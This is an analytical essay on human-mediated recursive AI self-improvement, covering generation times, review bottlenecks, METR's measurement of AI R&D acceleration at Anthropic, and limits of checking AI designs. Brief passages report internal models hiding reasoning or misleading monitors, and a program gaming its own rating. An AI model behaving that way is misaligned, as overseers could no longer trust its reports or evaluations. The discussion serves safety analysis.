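Suppose an engineer needs 20 days to judge each design. Infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long, no matter how fast the oracle worked, so capability could not go to infinity by a fixed date. The same is true if she needs only a minute per design. To meet the Zeno condition by halving her time in every round, she would have to judge the second design in 10 days, the third in 5, and the twenty-second in less than a second.

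A fixed human step limits growth much less than it may seem. Growth is still exponential if every round multiplies capability by the same factor, and faster than exponential if the factor rises. With 20-day rounds, the series above gets from 1 to 3,263,442 in 100 days. An engineer who needs a minute for each round leaves time for more than half a million rounds a year. In the economists' equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Once Ord includes generation times, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity becomes the normal case.

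He doubts that generation times could approach zero even with nobody in the loop. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and developing a better way of training a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly because it covers so little of what makes a system good. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organization Forethought, also puts the shortest delays in software, because of training time, and the longest in chip production, because factories have to be built. The engineer's 20 days therefore matter mainly for software. They would take up less than 3 percent of a two-year effort to produce a new chip.

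### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion with a minimum generation time might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum. Capability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate than in phase 0.
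- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

He assumes here that every round multiplies capability by about the same factor until capability nears the ceiling. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and it could be well below the limits of intelligence.

If people have to judge every design, phase 1 ends sooner, because the generation time cannot fall below the time they take to review a design. Phase 2 is then slower and lasts longer. The ceiling in phase 3 does not change, since waiting 20 days for approval does not make a chip or an algorithm worse.

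Ord shows that capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity. Many people living through phase 1 would conclude from such growth that it was heading for infinity, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether it is. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, also lists the time between generations among the things researchers need to study to learn whether improvement will accelerate. For a company with an oracle, the figure would be more useful if it also showed how much of each round was spent waiting for people.

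### A cycle of 100 days

Suppose the company's cycle takes 100 days: 50 of research labour, 30 of training and 20 of human judgement. The company then speeds up everything except the judgement.

| Change | Labour | Training | Judgement | Whole cycle | Judgement's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 days | 20% |
| Labour ten times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 days | 36% |
| Instant labour | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 days | 40% |
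| Instant labour, training cut to 3 days | 0 | 3 | 20 | 23 days | 87% |
| Judgement alone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 days | 100% |

Making labour ten times faster less than doubles the speed of the cycle, and making it instant only just doubles it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Judgement takes a fifth of the original cycle, so the company cannot go more than five times faster unless it spends less time on judgement.

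With only judgement left, 18 cycles fit in a year. If each one doubled capability, the company's system would be about 262,000 times as capable by the end of the year. At the original pace, the company would complete three cycles in that year, making the system 8 times as capable. It would still reach 262,000 times if it continued at that pace for 1,800 days, or just under five years, so human delay limits the speed of the loop far more than the eventual total.

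The time gained may still be valuable. Ord warns that AI research at ten times its normal pace would be dangerous even if nothing else about its course changed. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, he worries that if five years of progress arrived in one, society could miss the failures of moderately powerful systems, which might otherwise have led to regulation or better safety work. Progress in the last row of the table is exactly that fast, even with people taking their full 20 days.

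As the other steps get faster, removing people also speeds up the loop by a larger factor. Dropping human judgement would cut the original cycle from 100 days to 80, but it would cut the 23-day cycle to 3 days, making the loop almost eight times as fast.

The example assumes constant gains, and the total depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the first round doubles capability, the second adds 50 percent, the third adds 25 percent, and the gain keeps halving. Three rounds then make the system 3.75 times as capable, and 18 rounds make it about 4.8 times as capable. In that case, a faster cycle would mainly bring the company to about the same final capability sooner.

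Cutting training from 30 days to 3 also means forgoing some gains in capability. Forethought explains in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can either make a more capable model or train an equally capable one in half the time. A tenfold cut in training time therefore uses up a little over three doublings of efficiency that could have gone into capability.

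Forethought estimates very roughly that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency five times before progress becomes twice as fast. If the company also has to halve its training time, that rises to six doublings, so retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. The delay is greater if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple model where the first run takes 100 days, retraining lengthens an intelligence explosion from 5 months to 16.

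A company can use better algorithms to shorten training, but they won't help its staff read or make judgements any faster.

Research would probably still take time even if AI did all the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra AI researchers help only as far as the work can be divided among them. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments also include computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than it would have with a hundred Einsteins.

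Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends partly on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, they don't slow progress. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied which of these cases is right. If machines need many sequential steps, human judgement will take up a smaller share of the cycle than in the lower rows of the table.

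### The novelty bottleneck

The example gives people 20 days for every design, but a larger design might need more. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models human effort as something that grows with the task. The model breaks a task into E small decisions. For a fraction ν (nu) of them, the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so she has to tell it. She also has to check the results, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces the AI can handle. If each of these costs a constant amount of effort per decision, her total effort is

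H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the sum in brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations of tasks where 30 percent of the decisions were novel, a more capable AI lowered human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, where one unit is the effort of explaining one novel decision.

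In this model, human effort grows in proportion to the task unless all four numbers in the brackets are zero, in which case the person only has to make her request. Liang says the prediction most likely to be wrong is that there is nothing between these two cases. For example, an AI that learned during a task might need to ask less often as it went on, so human effort would grow more slowly than the task. The proportionality follows directly from the assumptions, so the simulations illustrate it but don't test it.

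When the model is combined with Ord's, a review that gets longer as the designs get larger can slow the loop far more than a review of fixed length. Suppose each successor is twice as capable as the last, but its design is also twice as large and takes twice as long to judge. If judgement is the only step that takes time, the rounds last 20 days, 40, 80, 160 and so on. The company completes four in the first year and ends with a system 16 times as capable, compared with 262,000 times when every review took 20 days. Capability rises on average by the same amount every 20 days, instead of growing exponentially.

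But the human time needed per decision can fall. Liang imagines a person who checks the AI often enough to keep the chance of no mistakes between checks at 80 percent or higher. If the AI gets 99 percent of its decisions right, she has to check after every 22 decisions. If it gets 99.9 percent right, she can wait for 223. Human effort is still proportional to the size of the task, but the second AI could take on a task ten times larger with about the same number of interruptions. The loop would slow down only if designs grew faster than the reliability of the systems producing them improved.

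### When the oracle supplies the ideas

Liang applies the model to recursive self-improvement and concludes that more copies of an AI will not produce new architectures or training methods faster, because each insight builds on the one before. But an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could do a year of this thinking in less than four days. In this part of the argument, H stands for the effort of either the AI or the people overseeing it. These are very different in the human-mediated loop, because the oracle's thinking uses no human time.

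This difference can be easy to miss because "novel" has two meanings. Liang calls a decision novel if the AI cannot predict what the person wants, but a training method may be new to science without being novel in that sense. If an engineer has given the oracle a measure of success and does not care how the successor works, the oracle can invent the method without asking her anything.

Anthropic describes a project that came close to this. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem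 and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, so people supplied very little of the new thinking. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and an oracle would have needed people to run the experiments.

Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the task when the goal is completely specified and a machine can check the result. But such cases may be rarer than they seem, because people often discover what they want only when they see a proposal. Someone who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may find out later that she objects to one that is barely legal. Similarly, a company that asks for a more capable successor may not think to rule out a system that costs twice as much to run, reasons in a form nobody can read, or acts without being asked, even if it would object to one.

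An oracle can still produce a complete design without knowing these preferences, and the company can build it. This is the main limit on how much the novelty bottleneck slows the loop. Work that needs people's ideas cannot continue without them, but when the oracle supplies the ideas, most of the remaining human effort is checking, and the company decides how much of that to do. Liang treats the effort of checking as depending on how much the person trusts the AI. An executor, who builds whatever the oracle proposes, does no checking.

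Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does. Even if AI could make the same improvements at the same cost, regulation or slow adoption might keep people involved. Their time would then slow the loop only while the regulation or slow adoption lasted.

### Which human steps can be shortened

In a real company, staff might spend much of the 20 days counted as judgement copying code, reserving compute and waiting for a manager to come back from holiday. Ordinary software and more frequent meetings could remove most of this delay without weakening any check. The company could also set its standards for the successor before training ends, and have engineers read the design during the training run.

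Hiring more reviewers helps if they can work on separate parts of the design, but they also have to combine their findings. Liang models this problem for teams whose members each work with AI. When AI multiplies each person's output by ten, the fastest team shrinks from 100 people to 18 but still needs 55 percent of the original time, because each member has to deal with much more work from the others. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much effort coordination takes, so they illustrate how such a limit arises but can't be used to predict its size.

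Software can take over checks that have a definite right answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic's Jack Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that organizations need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches what people intend. Such tools can save reviewers a lot of time, but someone still has to decide what the tools should test for.

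A reviewer can also save time by reading only part of a design, but her chance of finding a fault depends on how many there are. Suppose a design contains 1,000 decisions and she reads a random tenth of them, which takes 2 days instead of 20. She has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision if there are 30, but only a 10 percent chance if there is one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check for careless work, but it would probably miss a single change that turns an oracle into an agent.

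The time an engineer needs to understand a design is much harder to shorten. If she needs 20 days and gets an hour, she can still sign the approval form, but she would probably have signed it for a bad design too. Her approval is a check only if she would have refused a bad design and the company waits for her answer. A company might save time by asking a new system to design its successor while people are still testing the new one. The testers would then be monitors outside the loop, as in Drexler's proposal, and any fault they found might already be in the next design.

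Some checks also require waiting, since a company can't learn how a successor behaves over a month of use in less than a month. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord similarly argues that when AI is learning to do senior jobs, running more copies doesn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He also thinks that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding she would have gained from doing it herself. So saving time in one round may make staff worse or slower at judging the next.

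A step can also be meant to cause delay. Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain levels of capability and monthly limits on capability gains as possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI so that society and safety research could keep up. Faster reading or better software would not shorten such a delay. If a rule allowed the company in the example only one doubling every 100 days, the company would still be at its original pace even if each approval took a minute.

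## What has been measured where people still direct AI research

Researchers at AI companies already use the current model to help build the next one, and both the companies and outsiders have tried to measure how much this speeds up the work. The models are agents that write, run and correct code, while people decide what to work on. The measurements therefore apply to self-improvement with humans in the loop, but not to an oracle that only answers questions. The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, which has kept much of the underlying evidence secret.

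### Who does what at Anthropic

Anthropic has published both the share of its code that Claude writes and the amount of code each engineer adds to its codebase per day. The amount per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2024 level. The climb started when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste.

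Anthropic's data on code per engineer is the closest anyone has come to comparing an oracle with an agent inside an AI company. For about two years, its staff had chatbots that only answered questions, and the amount of code per engineer did not visibly change. But those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. An oracle as capable as the later model might have made a large difference even if engineers had to paste in everything it wrote.

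Some of what Claude now does would still be slow with an oracle. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. An oracle could have suggested each test, but the engineer would have had to run it and report the result.

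Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude now does a good deal of the first two kinds of work. On problems with no clear specification, it succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. People still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognize when an approach is a dead end.

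Researchers expected roughly this division of labour. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They saw reasoning, novelty and reliability as the main difficulties. Most also predicted that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. Models now score close to 100 percent on one such test, SWE-bench, in which they fix real bugs in open-source software, which raises the question of whether the predicted speed-up has happened.

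### From more code to faster research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, and Anthropic itself calls the figure almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, worked out what it might imply. The simplest version of the calculation is

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. U, the researcher uplift, is the factor by which a researcher's total useful output has risen. If researchers used to spend half their time coding (β = 0.5) and now produce eight times as much code (M = 8), the uplift is about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding.

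The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and discussing results. Kwa considered what would happen if it couldn't. A researcher with an infinitely fast coding assistant could then spend all her time on the other work instead of half of it, so she would do twice as much of it and need only twice as much code. Since code output rose eightfold, Kwa rules out this extreme case. In the less extreme cases that Kwa considers plausible, the uplift stays close to 2.8.

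The code itself is a weaker part of the argument. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing, and researchers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues at METR made to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, but it falls to about 2 in a version of the model that separates important code from unimportant code and assumes AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose.

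Anthropic's staff gave higher figures in a March 2026 poll of 130 of them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely.

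People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had and use much better models, so their error may not be as large or even in the same direction.

Even an accurate figure for researchers would not tell a company how much faster its research was going, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, the different estimates of researcher uplift have these consequences:

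| Evidence | Researchers' speed-up | Implied speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eight times the code, simplest calculation | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

In the document that accompanied Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. Kwa's estimate is consistent with that, but the staff's estimate is not unless Greenblatt's formula gives too much weight to labour.

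### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time employees at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

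The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR combined this with evidence it could not publish, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

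The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That estimate is probably too low if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which it may. Anthropic's earlier figures may also have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high.

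The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the change. Anthropic had a comparatively slow period before late 2025, so a return to normal progress would look like acceleration. The benchmark tasks have answers that a program can grade, so it is unclear how far the gains extend to messier work, including the research judgement that Anthropic says its staff still supply.

A lasting increase in the pace of progress is also different from one large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at the same rate as before. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference matters for the loop because a company can make one jump by finding a single good idea, while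 a lasting change of pace suggests that the research process has changed.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. So the doubling, if real, happened while people still directed the work, which is good evidence against the idea that a loop with humans in it has to run at a human pace.

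Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for the self-improvement loop, but it is also one of the hardest to evaluate because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot see how METR weighed, for example, a shortage of compute for experiments or the time people need to review Claude's code.

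Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Publishing everything might not settle the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

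METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

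### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

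Taken literally, METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would still be about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). Including any help AI gave before October 2025 would raise this figure.

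*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test and need more compute, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to provide it. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If AI's share is half, the same calculation implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

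It is debatable whether AI should get credit for this extra compute. Anthropic might not have bought it without AI that enabled its researchers to use it, so one could reasonably count it as an indirect effect of AI. But a company that cannot get more chips would not see this part of the acceleration, however good its AI was. Tadepalli's lower figure is therefore the better guide for a loop that must run on fixed hardware.

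Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same doubling and concludes that AI must be helping individual researchers enormously. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for other splits, and for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, and uses a range of two to three.
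2. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If their labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, and the compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. That means a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the necessary factor may be about ten.

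Cotra compares the result to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside the company. The estimate is close to the average of 12 in the informal October polls, in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. But METR considered those polls very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

Tadepalli's point considerably weakens the second step. With the usual growth in experimental compute, Anthropic would need nine times the labour to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. If it also tripled that compute, it would need only three times the labour. Kwa's July estimate of 2.5, which covers only coding, would then look about right without assuming that researchers had become ten times faster.

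### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic publishes risk reports that discuss, among other things, whether its models could automate research. In the February 2026 report, it concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed in a review released in May, but did not think the report had adequately supported the conclusion.

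One source of evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought it showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic criticism was that the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The human-mediated loop is such a case, since people may still do an essential part of the work while progress accelerates.

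By August, Anthropic had estimated in a new report that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further gains in ability.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure research speed to within 2 percent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless.

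A doubling in the rate of progress matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Around the beginning of November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

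METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These disagreements come partly from using different baselines. The August report compared Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress before it. A company could double its pace by METR's measure while being only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anyone who wants to stop the loop at a certain speed has to decide which baseline to use and who will measure the speed.

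### Whether newer models are better at improving AI

The loop accelerates only if each new model helps more with research than the last one did. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the pace in only two periods, so it cannot show whether the pace is still rising.

Anthropic compares successive models on a small research task. It gives each model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

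Mythos Preview is therefore far better than Opus 4 at this task. But people chose the task and the measure of success, and making a given program faster is only part of designing a better AI. The test also doesn't show why Mythos Preview is better. Earlier versions of Claude may have helped its developers a lot, or the improvement may come mostly from a larger training run and the ideas of Anthropic's staff.

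Weco's eight-day run produced seven successive improvements, but the agent that wrote them never changed. So neither experiment measures whether an improved system designs a better successor than its predecessor would have. To find out, a company would need to run a swap test between two generations of its model.

According to Kwa, the amount of code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, as stronger models came into use. The continued rise hints that newer models are more helpful than older ones, since otherwise the figure should have levelled off once everybody had learned to use them. But part of the rise may reflect people learning to hand over more work, and the later code may be less valuable than the earlier code.

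Cotra's third step suggests a way to test whether newer models help more than older ones. If ideas are getting harder to find, Anthropic's researchers need steadily more help to keep progress at twice its old pace, so even a pace that stayed constant for a year would be evidence that they do. The inference fails if hiring or extra compute for experiments made up the difference, and the public figures are not detailed enough to rule out either.

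### Extrapolating from one doubling

Some people infer from METR's assessment that full automation is near. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and that the assessment points to faster progress than *AI 2027* and most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz thought that AI might be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considered nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

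If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles again in the second year and again in the third, they will bring fourteen years' worth. One year of data is consistent with both patterns, and METR's range of estimates is wide enough to include a much smaller acceleration than either.

Past forecasts underestimated the first doubling, which is some reason to take the faster pattern seriously. Greenblatt, whose formula gives compute a large role, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But this does not make a second doubling likely, because people may have been wrong about how useful AI would be to researchers and still be right that ideas get harder to find.

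Anthropic does not treat full automation as certain. It describes one future in which progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement does not improve with more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short, but it considers this unlikely. In another, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still set the direction and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This loop would keep humans in it and run very fast, but it would rely on agents that can work for long periods without help. A hundred people with an oracle could hardly do the work of 10,000 if they had to start every experiment themselves.

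## Whether people can check what the AI designs

Human review slows the loop, but it makes the loop safer only if reviewers notice bad designs. An engineer who receives the oracle's plan for a successor has to judge whether the successor will work, whether it will also do things nobody wants, and whether the company should build it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

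### Working, misbehaving and being worth building

Staff can most easily test whether the successor works. The company has already chosen a measure of success, so staff can compare the old and new systems' scores.

Even a score can mislead. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and rated its own problem-solving rules. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts that one rule earned nearly the top rating without discovering anything important, by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. The article recommends that the system being improved not control its evaluator. The human-mediated loop already has this safeguard, since an oracle cannot alter its own score, but the company loses some of that protection if it also asks the oracle to write the tests.

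Unwanted behaviour is harder to find because nobody can list everything a system should not do. Programmers have a similar problem with logic bugs, in which software breaks unstated rules for how it ought to work. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that refunds the same order twice doesn't crash, so a test will reveal the fault only if somebody thought to request two refunds. Similarly, a successor can pass every test its reviewers thought of and still do something they never imagined.

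More testing helps, but slowly. If a successor gives 3,000 acceptable answers in a row, the reviewers can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 answers. A company that asks it a million questions a day might still get hundreds of bad answers daily. This calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones and that the system behaves the same way during tests as it does in use. The second assumption is already doubtful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that the companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it.

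AI companies already face this problem when one AI proposes how to train another. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception. The best methods reduced them significantly. But Anthropic cautioned that such tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that the gains had not been tested under extensive further training.

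No test can settle whether the company should build the successor. A system might behave exactly as its makers intended and still be a bad thing to own, because a thief could use it to design weapons. The answer depends on who could get hold of the system and how well the company can protect it. The company also has to decide before the training run, when it has only a plan to read. If the plan is a recipe for training a neural network, even a careful reader will learn little from it about how the finished system will behave.

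### Why checking might be easier than inventing

People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have found. An engineer could find two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 by dividing it by one prime after another, and she would succeed on the 23rd try. If someone tells her the answer is 83 and 97, she can check it with one multiplication. If AI designs are also much easier to check than to find, the company's staff can safely use an oracle much cleverer than they are.

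Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts have verified separately, and its users do not need to understand the proof. In November 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers have accepted the proof and no person has read it.

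Programmers can prove things about software too, although this used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program a huge variety of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Claude wrote the proofs and a checker confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

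Testing alone could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed while writing them. A company could ask its oracle for similar proofs whenever a design included ordinary software.

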